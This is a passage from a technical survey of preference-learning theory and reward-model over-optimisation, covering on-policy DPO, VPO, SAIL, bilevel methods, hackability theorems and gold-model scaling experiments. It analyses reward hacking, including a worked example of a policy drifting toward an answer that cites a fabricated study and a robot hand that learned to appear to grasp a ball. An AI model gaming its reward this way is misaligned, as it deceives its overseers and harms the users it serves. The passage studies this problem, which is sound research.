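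$$r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}=\big[r(y)+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big]-\beta\log\pi(y)$$

The bracketed expression does not depend on the policy, so it acts as an adjusted reward. The average of the last term is β times the policy's entropy. The constant factor still depends on how rare the rarest answers become.

All these results apply to whatever reward the algorithm receives. With the learned scores of 0, 1 and 2 from the bread example and no penalty, they guarantee that training converges to a policy that cites the fabricated study every time.

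### How fresh comparisons improve coverage

A theorem about the true reward has to include the labellers. Suppose that they now check citations, so their choices follow the true rewards of 0 for the vague answer A, 2 for the accurate answer B and 1 for the polished answer C. The reward model still overrates C. If the policy gives the three answers with probabilities 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, a batch of 1,000 pairs contains about 6 that set B against C, too few to show which is better. If the policy then moves to the optimum for the faulty scores at β = 0.25, it gives B 34% of the time and C 64%. The next 1,000 pairs contain about 440 that set B against C, and B wins about 73% of them. The policy update has made C common enough to produce the evidence that corrects its score.

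Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, turned this intuition into a theorem. They analysed *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which fits the policy to comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO rearranges the formula for the best penalised policy to give the reward:

$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z$$

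The unknown log *Z* cancels in a comparison between two answers to the same prompt, so the Bradley–Terry formula can use the policy's log-ratios as scores. An algorithm can then fit the policy directly to the labellers' choices. The on-policy version repeats this in rounds, each with *n* new pairs of answers from the current policy.

Kim and colleagues measure coverage by comparing how much the answers vary. Their coverage factor *C* is the largest ratio, over all combinations of features, between the variance under the target policy and the variance under the sampling policy. If the target policy cites studies in half its answers and the sampling policy almost never does, *C* is large. They proved that if the policy's parameters lie within distance *r*ₖ of the target before a round, then with high probability they lie within *r*ₖ₊₁ afterwards, where

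$$r_{k+1}^2\;\approx\;\frac{\text{constant}}{n}\;C(r_k)$$

up to logarithmic factors. *C*(*r*) is the worst coverage factor among policies within distance *r* of the target. A smaller distance means better coverage, which makes the next batch more informative and the next distance smaller still.

The table shows this recursion starting from a distance of 3, using the crude upper bound *C*(*r*) = e²ʳ. The batch size is illustrative and makes the constant divided by *n* equal to 0.005.

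| Round | Distance before | Coverage factor | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 403 | 1.42 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 17 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 1.8 | 0.095 |
| 4 | 0.095 | 1.2 | 0.078 |

After that the distance barely changes, because the noise in a single batch limits how small it can get. A learner that took every comparison from the starting policy would keep the coverage factor of 403 and would need more than 300 batches of this size to get as close. The batches must also exceed a minimum size. With a tenth as many comparisons per round, the first round gives a bound of 4.5, which is larger than the starting distance.

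The full theorem has the same form. Let *R* be an upper bound on the distance from the starting parameters to the target, and *C* the coverage factor at that distance. On-policy DPO needs on the order of *R*²/ε² or *C* ln(*R*/ε) comparisons, whichever is larger, to get the parameters within ε of the target. In the worst case, any method that relies on comparisons from the starting policy needs about *C*/ε². Both need roughly *C* comparisons at the outset, because labellers can choose a good answer only if the starting policy writes one, and *C* can grow exponentially with *R*.

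Kim and colleagues conclude that, if coverage improves fast enough, engineers should collect large batches of comparisons at the beginning, when coverage is poor, and again at the end, when precision matters. They also prove that the dependence on coverage disappears if half of each batch is drawn from a fixed distribution, designed in advance to spread the samples over all the features. Two rounds are then enough, but computing the design requires considering every possible prompt and answer.

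The theorem also requires the reference policy to stay fixed between rounds. REBEL, an algorithm that Kim and colleagues criticise on this point, instead penalises distance from the previous round's policy, so each perfect round multiplies the probabilities by another factor of e^(*r*/β). Repeating these rounds maximises expected reward but does not stop at the penalised optimum. With the faulty scores for the bread answers, ten rounds at β = 1 would have the same effect as one round at β = 0.1, which puts C at 99.9%.

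### Testing answers that the policy rarely gives

On-policy sampling tests the answers the policy already gives. If a good answer is rare and has a low estimated score, the policy may keep giving it rarely, and the labellers will rarely see it. Exploration theory usually addresses this with optimism, which means choosing, among the reward functions that fit the data about equally well, the one with the highest achievable expected reward, and optimizing the policy for it. If that reward function overestimates the reward, labels on the policy's next answers will reveal the error.

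Chen and colleagues set out an algorithm of this kind, value-incentivised preference optimisation (VPO), which Cen and colleagues published in 2025. VPO fits the reward by minimising

$$\ell(r)-\alpha\,J^*(r)$$

where ℓ is the usual loss on all the comparisons so far, and *J*\*(*r*) is the highest penalised value that any policy could achieve if *r* were the true reward. To cancel the arbitrary shift that comparisons leave in the scores, VPO subtracts from *J*\* the average score of answers written by a fixed calibration policy. After the same substitution that DPO uses, the bonus becomes a simple term in the policy's loss that makes the calibration policy's answers less probable.

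The guarantee concerns *regret*, the total amount by which the policies used in *T* rounds fall short of the best penalised policy under the true reward. Each round adds one comparison. If the true reward is linear in *d* known features, and *r*ₘₐₓ limits the length of its parameter vector, then with high probability

$$\text{Regret}\;\le\;\tilde O\Big(e^{\,2r_{\max}+r_{\max}/\beta}\,\sqrt{\kappa\,d\,T}\Big)$$

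where κ is the largest ratio between an answer's probability under the calibration policy and its probability under the reference policy, and the tilde hides logarithmic factors. The average shortfall per round therefore falls as 1/√*T*, so four times as many rounds halve the bound.

This guarantee covers the true reward, but its constant can make the bound too large to be useful. With *r*ₘₐₓ = 2 and β = 0.1, the exponential factor is e²⁴, or about 26 billion, and the bound becomes informative only after roughly 10²⁰ comparisons. Chen and colleagues describe a refinement by Li and Yan (2025) that updates the calibration policy during training and draws the two answers in each pair from successive policies. For problems with a single situation, the refined method's regret grows as *T* to the power (β+1)/(β+2), or about *T*^0.52 at β = 0.1, with no exponential factor.

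### When the reward moves with the policy

In the loop itself, the policy improves against a learned reward that changes whenever engineers refit it. This removes the usual tool for proving improvement, the *performance difference lemma*. For a single prompt, the lemma states that

$$J_r(\pi')-J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi'}\big[A_r^{\pi}(y)\big]$$

The gain in expected reward from replacing policy π with π′ equals the average advantage of the new policy's answers, where an answer's advantage is its reward minus the old policy's average reward. For longer tasks, the average also covers the situations that the new policy visits. An update that favours actions with positive advantages must therefore raise the expected reward, and the gains from many updates can be summed in a proof.

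As Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment*, point out, the lemma requires a reward that does not depend on the policy. If refitting changes the reward from *r* to *r*′ because the policy's answers have changed, an extra term appears:

$$J_{r'}(\pi')-J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi'}\big[A_r^{\pi}(y)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi'}\big[r'(y)-r(y)\big]$$

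The extra term can have either sign. When the bread policy moves to the optimum at β = 0.25, its average learned reward rises from 0.31 to 1.63. If refitting then lowers C's score from 2 to −1 and leaves the other scores unchanged, the new policy's average drops to −0.30, which is 0.61 below where it started. The lemma still holds for the true reward, but nobody can compute the advantages it requires.

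Theorists deal with the dependence by writing it into the problem. Li, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models*, give the *bilevel* formulation, in which one optimisation problem contains another:

$$\min_r\;-\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\pi_r}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(y_{\text{chosen}})-r(y_{\text{rejected}})\big)\big]$$

$$\text{where}\quad \pi_r=\arg\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

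The lower problem is ordinary penalised training. The upper problem is to find a reward model that predicts the labellers' choices on the answers that training against it would produce. An ordinary refit holds the answers fixed, so its gradient has one term, which improves the predictions. The bilevel gradient has a second term, because changing the reward changes the policy and hence the answers that labellers compare.

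*Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal, 2026) analyses an algorithm that resembles the actual loop. The algorithm keeps a separate reward model, takes several policy-gradient steps against it, and then updates the reward model once using an estimate of the full bilevel gradient. It needs about 1/ε² samples to bring the average squared length of that gradient down to ε, compared with 1/ε³ for the best earlier method. Some error remains if the policy network cannot represent the ideal policies or the critic is inaccurate. The proof also assumes that policy training has no local optima that fall short of the global one, and that small changes in the reward shift the trained policy smoothly.

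*Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (Saxena and Aggarwal, 2026) drops those two assumptions and allows constraints such as a safety budget. It replaces each reward with a biased coin flip that has the same mean. The reward model's parameters then affect only the coins' probabilities, so the log-derivative trick can estimate how those parameters affect an entire training run. The bound on the number of samples needed to reach error ε is about 1/ε⁸, so halving the error multiplies the bound by 256.

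These two papers prove convergence to a stationary point, where the gradient is close to zero, but that point may not be the best reward model. Even the best solution of the bilevel problem need not give the best policy, because the upper objective averages over pairs that the policy generates, so it can improve through a change in the pairs rather than better predictions. Suppose there are two possible answers, with β = 1, a uniform reference policy and a true score gap of 2. Labellers prefer the better answer 88% of the time, and the best penalised policy also gives it 88% of the time. That policy has a loss of 0.624, while a policy that gives the better answer 75% of the time has a loss of only 0.590. The second policy implies worse predictions, but it produces fewer pairs of identical answers, for which the labeller's choice can't be predicted better than by a coin flip.

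### SAIL and its penalty

Self-improving alignment (SAIL), a method from 2024, collapses the two levels into one. It uses the same substitution as DPO, replacing the reward model with the policy's log-ratios. The objective then depends only on the policy's parameters, although the pairs still come from the current policy. Theorems about SAIL therefore cover a loop without a separate reward model that could make errors.

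Wu and colleagues asked whether gradient ascent finds the best value of this objective. They assumed log-linear policies, whose logits are weighted sums of fixed features. They also assumed that every change in the weights has some minimum effect on the policy's outputs. The objective is then well behaved near the starting policy, in the sense that it curves downwards in every direction. This implies the *Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition*

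$$\lVert\nabla J\rVert^2\ge 2\mu\,(J_{\max}-J)$$

for some positive μ. Under this condition the gradient cannot vanish below the maximum, and exact gradient ascent closes the gap at an exponential rate.

The proof covers only parameters whose distance from the start, multiplied by β, is below about 0.174. Since the feature vectors have length at most 1, the score gap between two answers cannot exceed 0.35, and the policy can predict a preference of at most 59% to 41%. If labellers agree more strongly than that on some pair, the parameters that give the correct scores lie outside the region the proof covers.

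To extend it, Wu and colleagues add a second penalty, proportional to KL(π_ref ‖ π), and call the result SAIL-RevKL. The new penalty, which they call a reverse KL, has the opposite direction to the usual penalty. It averages over the reference policy's answers, so it becomes very large if the trained policy almost stops giving an answer that the reference policy gives often. For log-linear policies, it adds downward curvature everywhere. If its weight is large enough, this exceeds the unfavourable curvature of the original objective throughout a chosen ball around the starting parameters, and the algorithm projects the parameters back into the ball after each step. They report that about (1/ε) log(1/ε) samples then bring the penalised objective within ε of its maximum.

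There are two reasons for caution about that rate. The paper assumes a small limit on how fast the gradient can change, because the limit that follows from its other assumptions is too large to give a meaningful rate. In addition, the stated bound multiplies the initial gap at each step by

$$\frac{L}{\mu}\big(1-2\eta\mu+\eta^2L^2\big)$$

where η is the step size and *L* is the limit on the gradient's rate of change. Even at the best step size, this factor is below 1 only if *L*/μ is less than about 1.62, which means that the objective must curve almost equally in every direction. Standard theory gives exponential convergence for any ratio when a function has both properties, so the restriction probably reflects a loose proof.

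The added penalty also changes which policy maximises the objective. Wu and colleagues bound the resulting loss on the original objective, but engineers cannot eliminate that loss by shrinking the penalty, because the guarantee holds only above a minimum penalty weight. In their language-model experiments, GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers with the preferred answers in the UltraFeedback dataset. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model had a win rate of 23% when trained with plain SAIL and 34% with SAIL-RevKL. When they trained only the last layer, which is closest to the theorem's setting, the win rate rose from 5% to 13%, and the model still lost 59% of the comparisons.

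### Learning a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning has the same two-level structure, but its upper problem is more convenient. In *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2022) choose the reward under which the best entropy-regularised policy makes the recorded demonstrations most probable. The demonstrations stay fixed as the policy changes, so the objective cannot improve through changes in the data.

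If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the gradient of the log-likelihood is proportional to a difference between averages:

$$\nabla_w\log L\;\propto\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrations}}[\phi]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_w}[\phi]$$

Here *w* is the vector of weights and φ the vector of features. If experts cite a study in 30% of their answers and the policy does so in 50%, the update lowers the reward for citing. The weights stop changing once the policy's feature averages match the experts'.

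Older methods trained a policy almost to completion before each reward update. Zeng and colleagues alternate a single policy-improvement step with a single reward step, and prove that this converges to a stationary point at a known rate. With a linear reward, the method reaches the same solution as *maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning*, which picks the most random policy that matches the demonstrators' feature averages. This guarantees a match only on the measured features. If no feature distinguishes real studies from invented ones, a policy that cites invented studies 30% of the time can match experts who cite real studies 30% of the time.

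### What the theorems assume and which convergence they prove

The results on true reward assume that it is *realisable*, meaning that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces it exactly. If the true reward depends on whether a cited study exists and no feature records this, more comparisons will make the fit more precise but still wrong. Kim and colleagues note that their proof tolerates a mismatch, with an added error. Many of the theorems also assume log-linear policies. Wu and colleagues defend this assumption by comparing it to training only a network's last layer. The comparison is inexact for a model that writes token by token, because such a model normalises its probabilities at every token, so the log-probability of a whole answer is not a linear score minus one constant for the prompt.

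The theorems on comparisons also assume honest labels, meaning that labellers' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula applied to the true reward. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that with any other source of labels, on-policy DPO converges to that source's preferences. Li and colleagues relax the assumption by letting every preference probability be wrong by up to ρ. Protecting SAIL against the worst such error amounts to adding a penalty of ρβ times the average absolute difference between the log-ratios of two sampled answers.

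The test was a simulation with 12 possible answers per prompt and labels biased by up to 7.5 percentage points. The penalty cut the worst-case loss from 0.6960 to 0.6932, which is almost the same as the 0.6931 loss of a model that predicts 50% for every comparison. The average difference in log-ratios also fell, from 0.49 to 0.0025. The robust policy had hardly moved from the reference policy, and bad labels did not harm it because it had learned almost nothing from the labels.

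The table shows whether each result concerns the parameters, the learned reward or the true reward.

| Result | What the algorithm updates | Main assumptions | What converges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues; Mei and colleagues | Policy, against a fixed reward | Exact gradients, a separate logit for every action | Learned reward, to its maximum |
| Kim and colleagues | Policy, from fresh comparisons | Realisable reward, log-linear policy, honest labels, large batches | Policy, to the best one for true reward minus the KL penalty |
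| VPO | Reward and policy, with an optimism bonus | Linear reward, honest labels, exact optimisation in each round | True reward minus the KL penalty, to its maximum on average |
| Saxena and colleagues; Saxena and Aggarwal | Separate reward model and policy | Smoothness; for the first, also well-behaved policy training | Reward parameters, to a stationary point |
| Wu and colleagues | Policy only | Log-linear policy, bounded parameters, slowly changing gradient | Penalised SAIL objective, to its maximum |
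| Li and colleagues | Policy only | Log-linear policy, finitely many answers, bounded label error | Policy parameters, to near a stationary point |
| Zeng and colleagues | Reward and policy, from demonstrations | Smoothness; for the match to maximum entropy, a linear reward | Reward parameters, to a stationary point |

Only the results of Kim and colleagues and of VPO give guarantees about the true reward. Both rely on finding the best fit exactly in each round, whereas the loop takes noisy policy-gradient steps. The two bilevel papers by Saxena and co-authors keep the separate reward model and the gradient steps, but they prove only that the reward parameters approach a stationary point. None of these theorems shows that policy-gradient training against a separate, repeatedly refitted reward model maximises the true reward.

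## The case that training exploits errors in the reward model

Pessimists about training against a learned reward accept that it can raise that reward, but they think it does so partly by exploiting the reward model's errors. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. The harder an algorithm searches for high scores, the more those scores tend to come from error. Training can therefore favour overrated answers even when the reward model is accurate on average.

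### Why high scores attract errors

Suppose the true rewards of 1,000 answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model adds an independent error to each, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, so it overrates answers as often as it underrates them. The highest score will be about 4.6 above the average, but that answer's true reward will be only about 2.3 above the average, and the other 2.3 will be error. The errors roughly cancel across all 1,000 answers, but choosing the highest score selects an answer with a large positive error.

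Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. If true rewards have variance *V*ₓ, errors have variance *V*ₑ, and both average zero, then an answer with learned score *s* has an expected true reward of

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{true}\mid s]=s\cdot\frac{V_x}{V_x+V_e}$$

This holds exactly when both are normally distributed, and approximately when the errors stay within a narrow range. It is one version of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. With errors of this kind, some of the optimization is wasted, but the true reward still rises whenever the score does. For the true reward to fall, either the errors must have much heavier tails or the relation between score and quality must break down.

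Gao and colleagues attribute exploitation mainly to such a breakdown. Suppose that, among the answers labellers compared, longer ones were always better. The reward model learns to favour length, and the policy then writes answers longer than any in the data, even though the extra length no longer improves them. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue mainly that strong optimisation pushes the policy into regions that the reward model's training data barely covered, where superficial features dominate the score. They also hypothesise that compressing many human values into one number makes exploitation inevitable. A valid proof and a fabricated argument can get the same score, and the fabricated one is often easier to produce.

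### The bread example, carried to the end

The three answers about bread show how the true reward can rise and then collapse. The starting policy is the same as before, and the learned rewards are still 0 for the vague answer A, 1 for the accurate answer B and 2 for the polished answer C. Now suppose C's fabricated study makes it worthless, so the true rewards are 0, 1 and 0. The average true reward is then B's share of the answers. The table gives the best policy under the KL-penalised objective as β falls.

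| β | A | B | C | Average learned reward | Average true reward | KL from start (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.700 | 0.290 | 0.010 | 0.31 | 0.290 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.448 | 0.505 | 0.047 | 0.60 | 0.505 | 0.15 |
| 0.471 | 0.183 | 0.634 | 0.183 | 1.00 | 0.634 | 0.78 |
| 0.235 | 0.010 | 0.290 | 0.700 | 1.69 | 0.290 | 2.93 |
| 0.217 | 0.005 | 0.223 | 0.772 | 1.77 | 0.223 | 3.27 |
| 0.1 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 2.00 | 0.001 | 4.59 |

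Writing *u* for e^(1/β), the average true reward is

$$\frac{0.29\,u}{0.70+0.29\,u+0.01\,u^2}$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.01*u*² = 0.70, so the true reward peaks when C has become as common as A, at *u* = √70 and β ≈ 0.47. As β falls further, B loses more probability to C than it gains from A. At β ≈ 0.235 the true reward has returned to its starting value, and the shares of A and C have exactly swapped. Training has replaced vague answers with fabricated ones, and the learned reward has risen from 0.31 to 1.69.

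The learned and true rewards have a correlation of 0.91 on the starting policy's answers, so an evaluation of the reward model on those answers would have looked reassuring.

Gradient steps lead to the same result in a different way. With no penalty and exact steps of size 1, B reaches 87% after seven steps, while C slips slightly below its initial 1%. The true reward climbs to about 0.99 by around step 150 and stays above 0.97 for more than 200 steps. The learned reward stays near 1 for most of that time, so training appears to have converged. But C's learned reward is still a full point above the average, so C's share keeps growing, slowly at first because C is so rare. At around step 300, C goes from a tenth of the answers to more than half within about ten steps, and the true reward falls toward zero.

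Errors on rare answers can therefore take a long time to do damage. Under the simplified conditions described earlier, Shang and colleagues proved that errors on sufficiently improbable answers barely affect the policy over any fixed length of training, even with exact gradients. However, how probable those answers can be falls exponentially with the length of training.

### When a proxy cannot be hacked

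One might hope for a reward model whose errors are harmless however hard the policy optimises it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when such a proxy exists. They call two reward functions *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains a pair π and π′ that the two functions rank in opposite orders:

$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

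If there is no such pair, raising the proxy can never lower the true reward. This is trivially true in two cases. A constant reward function is unhackable because it ranks no policy above another, and two functions that rank all policies identically are unhackable because they amount to the same objective. The main theorem is that these are the only unhackable cases in any environment with finitely many situations and actions, if the set of policies contains an open set. An open set is one in which every policy can change its probabilities slightly in any direction without leaving the set. The set of all policies that give every action a nonzero probability contains an open set, and so does the set of all policies that come close to maximising the proxy.

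This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each situation. If two such sums rank the policies in a region the same way, they must rank all policies the same way.

The condition is stricter than ranking every pair of answers correctly. Suppose answers A, B and C have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and a reward model scores them 0, 1 and 3. The ranking is correct. But a policy that always gives B has a true reward of 1 and a learned reward of 1, while a policy that gives C 40% of the time and A otherwise has a true reward of 0.8 and a learned reward of 1.2 on average. The worse policy therefore gets the higher learned reward. For a single prompt, only a learned reward that equals the true reward up to a constant shift and a positive rescaling avoids this.

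The result changes for a finite set of policies, such as those that never randomise. Skalse and colleagues prove that if at least two policies in the set behave differently, every reward function has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the original. Their example is a robot that chooses which rooms to clean from an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because ignoring the kitchen never reverses the true ranking of two choices. Rewarding only the attic makes the proxy hackable, since it then ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. Language models choose their outputs at random, and training adjusts the probabilities by small amounts, so the stricter theorem is the relevant one for them.

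Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable" and that engineers cannot safely optimise them. The first claim follows from the theorem, since no learned reward matches the true one exactly. The second goes beyond the theorem, which doesn't establish whether training will ever reach the policies that the two rewards rank differently. Skalse and colleagues themselves warn that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. The definition is also symmetric, so a reward can count as hackable because of a policy with a low learned reward and a high true reward, which training is unlikely to find. Skalse and colleagues report that in experiments by Pan and colleagues with deliberately flawed reward functions, hacking occurred in five of nine settings.

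*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw et al., 2025) later proposed a less strict definition. It applies only to proxies that correlate with the true reward under the reference policy, and counts one as hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. The reward model that scores 0, 1 and 3 is not hackable under this definition, because the answer it scores highest is also the best one. The reward model in the bread example is hackable despite its correlation of 0.91, because always giving C earns a true reward of 0, while the starting policy earned 0.29.

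### Small average error, large loss

Engineers usually judge a reward model by its error on held-out data, but a small error guarantees little about the trained policy. Suppose a policy gives the accurate answer B almost every time and the fabricated answer C once in a million. The true rewards are 1 for B and 0 for C, but the reward model scores B at 1 and C at 2. Its mean squared error over the policy's answers is 2² × 10⁻⁶, or 0.000004, and a test set of 100,000 random comparisons would probably not contain any C. Yet the policy that maximises the learned reward always gives C, so full optimisation lowers the average true reward from almost 1 to 0. If C appeared once in a billion answers instead, the error would be a thousand times smaller, but full optimisation would still lower the average true reward to 0.

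This construction describes the maximum of the learned reward, and a real run may stop long before reaching it. With exact steps of size 1 and a separate logit for each answer, C would need about half a million steps to overtake B. A KL penalty would also keep B ahead as long as β stayed above about 0.07. A small average error can be enough when optimisation is limited, but engineers can't work out the limit from the average error alone.

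Nor would a cleverer algorithm remove the problem. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, studied algorithms that use a reward model to choose among a fixed policy's answers. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error over that policy's answers. They prove that for any such algorithm there is a problem on which it falls short of some better policy by at least

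$$\frac14\sqrt{C^\star\,\varepsilon^2}$$

Here *C*\* measures how poorly the fixed policy covers the better policy's answers, and the theorem requires it to be at least 16. If the better policy always gives an answer that the fixed policy gives once in 10,000 tries, *C*\* is 10,000. A reward model with a mean squared error of 0.0001 then allows a shortfall of at least 0.25, on a scale where the best answer can be worth 1.

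Suppose that one of two rare answers is excellent, the other is worthless, and the reward model scores both halfway between. The model's average error is tiny because both answers are rare. But the two scores are equal, so no algorithm can use them to identify the excellent answer. An algorithm that favours one answer will do badly if the other is the excellent one.

Collecting more comparisons does not help if they keep leaving out the same answers. Zhu and colleagues show that, for any number of comparisons, there are problems on which the policy that maximises a standard maximum-likelihood fit falls at least 0.1 short of the best policy on average. This can happen, for example, when a poor answer appears in only one comparison and wins it by luck. A fit that gives each answer its own score will then push that answer's score as high as the fit's constraints allow.

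Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy give the strongest version of the pessimists' conclusion in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026). Under conditions that they describe as natural, virtually any objective that judges an agent by outcomes, instead of grading its actions directly, leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe. They also prove that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount averts the catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes. The bread example shows the same pattern, since moderate optimisation more than doubled the true reward before further optimisation destroyed it.

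### Measuring over-optimisation with a gold model

These arguments don't establish how soon the true reward falls in practice. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, by Leike and colleagues (2018), gave an early demonstration. They froze a fully trained reward model for an Atari game and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The learned reward kept rising while the game score fell sharply.

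Gao and colleagues were the first to measure the effect systematically in language models. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using PPO with no KL penalty in most runs, and tracked the gold score as the policy moved away from its starting point.

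The gold score rose and then fell. Writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, they found that this formula fits the reinforcement-learning runs:

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta_{\text{RL}}\log d)$$

The coefficient β_RL comes from the fit and has nothing to do with the penalty weight β. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at

$$d_{\text{peak}}=e^{\alpha/\beta_{\text{RL}}-1},\qquad R_{\text{peak}}=\beta_{\text{RL}}\,d_{\text{peak}}$$

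The formula returns to zero when *d* is e times its value at the peak, which corresponds to about 7.4 times the divergence at the peak. At that point the policy is no better than it was at the start.

They also tested best-of-*n* sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged, draws *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The gold score there followed *d*(α − β*d*), with its own coefficients. They chose this form using data up to *n* = 1,000, and its predictions held when they tested it up to *n* = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula has a known flaw in that it implies an infinitely steep rise at the starting policy.

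Policies could be optimized further against larger reward models before the gold score began to fall. Across the reinforcement-learning runs, α could be held constant while β_RL decreased smoothly as the reward model grew. Small changes in β_RL have a large effect because it appears in an exponent. With an illustrative α of 1, reducing β_RL from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 to 20 nats and raises the peak gold score from 1.36 to 1.79.

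More comparisons also helped, but the pattern was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. Above that, more data gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. Going over the same comparisons four times instead of once did not change the gold score, but using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than the smaller one, because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same distance. Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, so this is weak evidence about much larger policies. They also cautioned that none of their models could deliberately manipulate a reward model, and that their formulas might not hold for models that could.

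The gold-model design also leaves out labellers' own mistakes. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball. A gold model that made the same mistake as the labellers would have recorded this as a success.

### What later measurements confirmed and qualified

Later work found the same rise and fall with other training methods. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov and colleagues fitted the same formula to results from methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. In place of the gold score, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the trained policy's answer to one from the dataset. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. Correcting the training objective for answer length did not prevent over-optimisation. Leaving out the separate reward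 model therefore does not remove the problem, because the policy can still overfit the comparisons.

The role of data, which Gao and colleagues could not describe neatly, now has a candidate formula. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the choice of an answer as a selection among many options whose true rewards are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the policy may move at most *K* nats from a starting policy that knows nothing about the rewards, an inequality from information theory limits its gain to

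$$\Delta\le\frac{K}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2}\quad\text{for every }t>0$$

The best choice of *t* gives Δ ≤ σ√(2*K*), which accounts for the early growth with the square root of KL. A second bound comes from the data. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers, of which only a fraction *p* suit a given prompt, and the policy knows nothing about the rest. Together the bounds give

$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

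Once *K* exceeds the logarithm of the number of comparisons, moving further from the starting policy cannot raise the limit, though it still gives the policy more room to exploit errors. The useful distance therefore grows only with that logarithm.

To test the prediction, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score followed √log *M* closely. For their smallest reward model, with noiseless labels, √log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for log *M*, 80.3% for √*M* and 57.1% for a straight line. The first two curves fit almost equally well, and under either one, each further gain requires multiplying the number of comparisons. The experiments used best-of-*n* sampling and a reweighting of sampled answers that approximates the KL-penalised optimum. They did not test policy-gradient training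 or human labels.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested whether more accurate reward models produce better policies. Their reward models were language models that judged which of two stories was better, either directly or after writing out their reasoning. The gold standard was a larger model, with 32 billion parameters, trained to predict votes on Reddit stories. On a fixed set of human-written stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold standard more often than the direct judges did at every size tested. But when the judges supplied the preferences for online DPO, policies trained on the direct judges' preferences reached higher peak gold ratings in seven of eight matched comparisons.

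In the main comparison, both the judge and the policy had 4 billion parameters. The policy trained with the reasoning judge peaked at a gold Elo rating of 803 and fell to 501 by step 460. An untrained version of the same judge produced a policy rated 542 at the same step, even though the untrained judge was far less accurate on the fixed test. The policy trained with the judge that answered directly peaked at 961.

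Consistent with the theorems, the judges' accuracy on fixed data did not determine how well the trained policies performed. The results do not show that written reasoning makes judges easier to exploit, because the two kinds of judge also differed in their training. The ranking also depends on the gold model, and a small follow-up with another judge was inconclusive.

### The reply that a frozen reward model is the worst case

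In each of these experiments, the reward model, the set of comparisons or the judge supplying new preferences stayed fixed while the policy optimised against it. Optimists reply that this is the worst case, and that repeatedly collecting comparisons of the policy's latest answers is meant to avoid it, since exploiting an error makes the overrated answer common enough for labellers to correct its score. The theorem of Huang and colleagues also takes the reward model as given, and the bound of Aouad and colleagues assumes that nobody chooses comparisons in response to what the policy does. Neither result applies directly to training that keeps collecting new comparisons in this way.

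Some experimental evidence supports the reply. Wolf and colleagues found that over-optimisation tended to shrink over repeated rounds, although a small amount remained after four.

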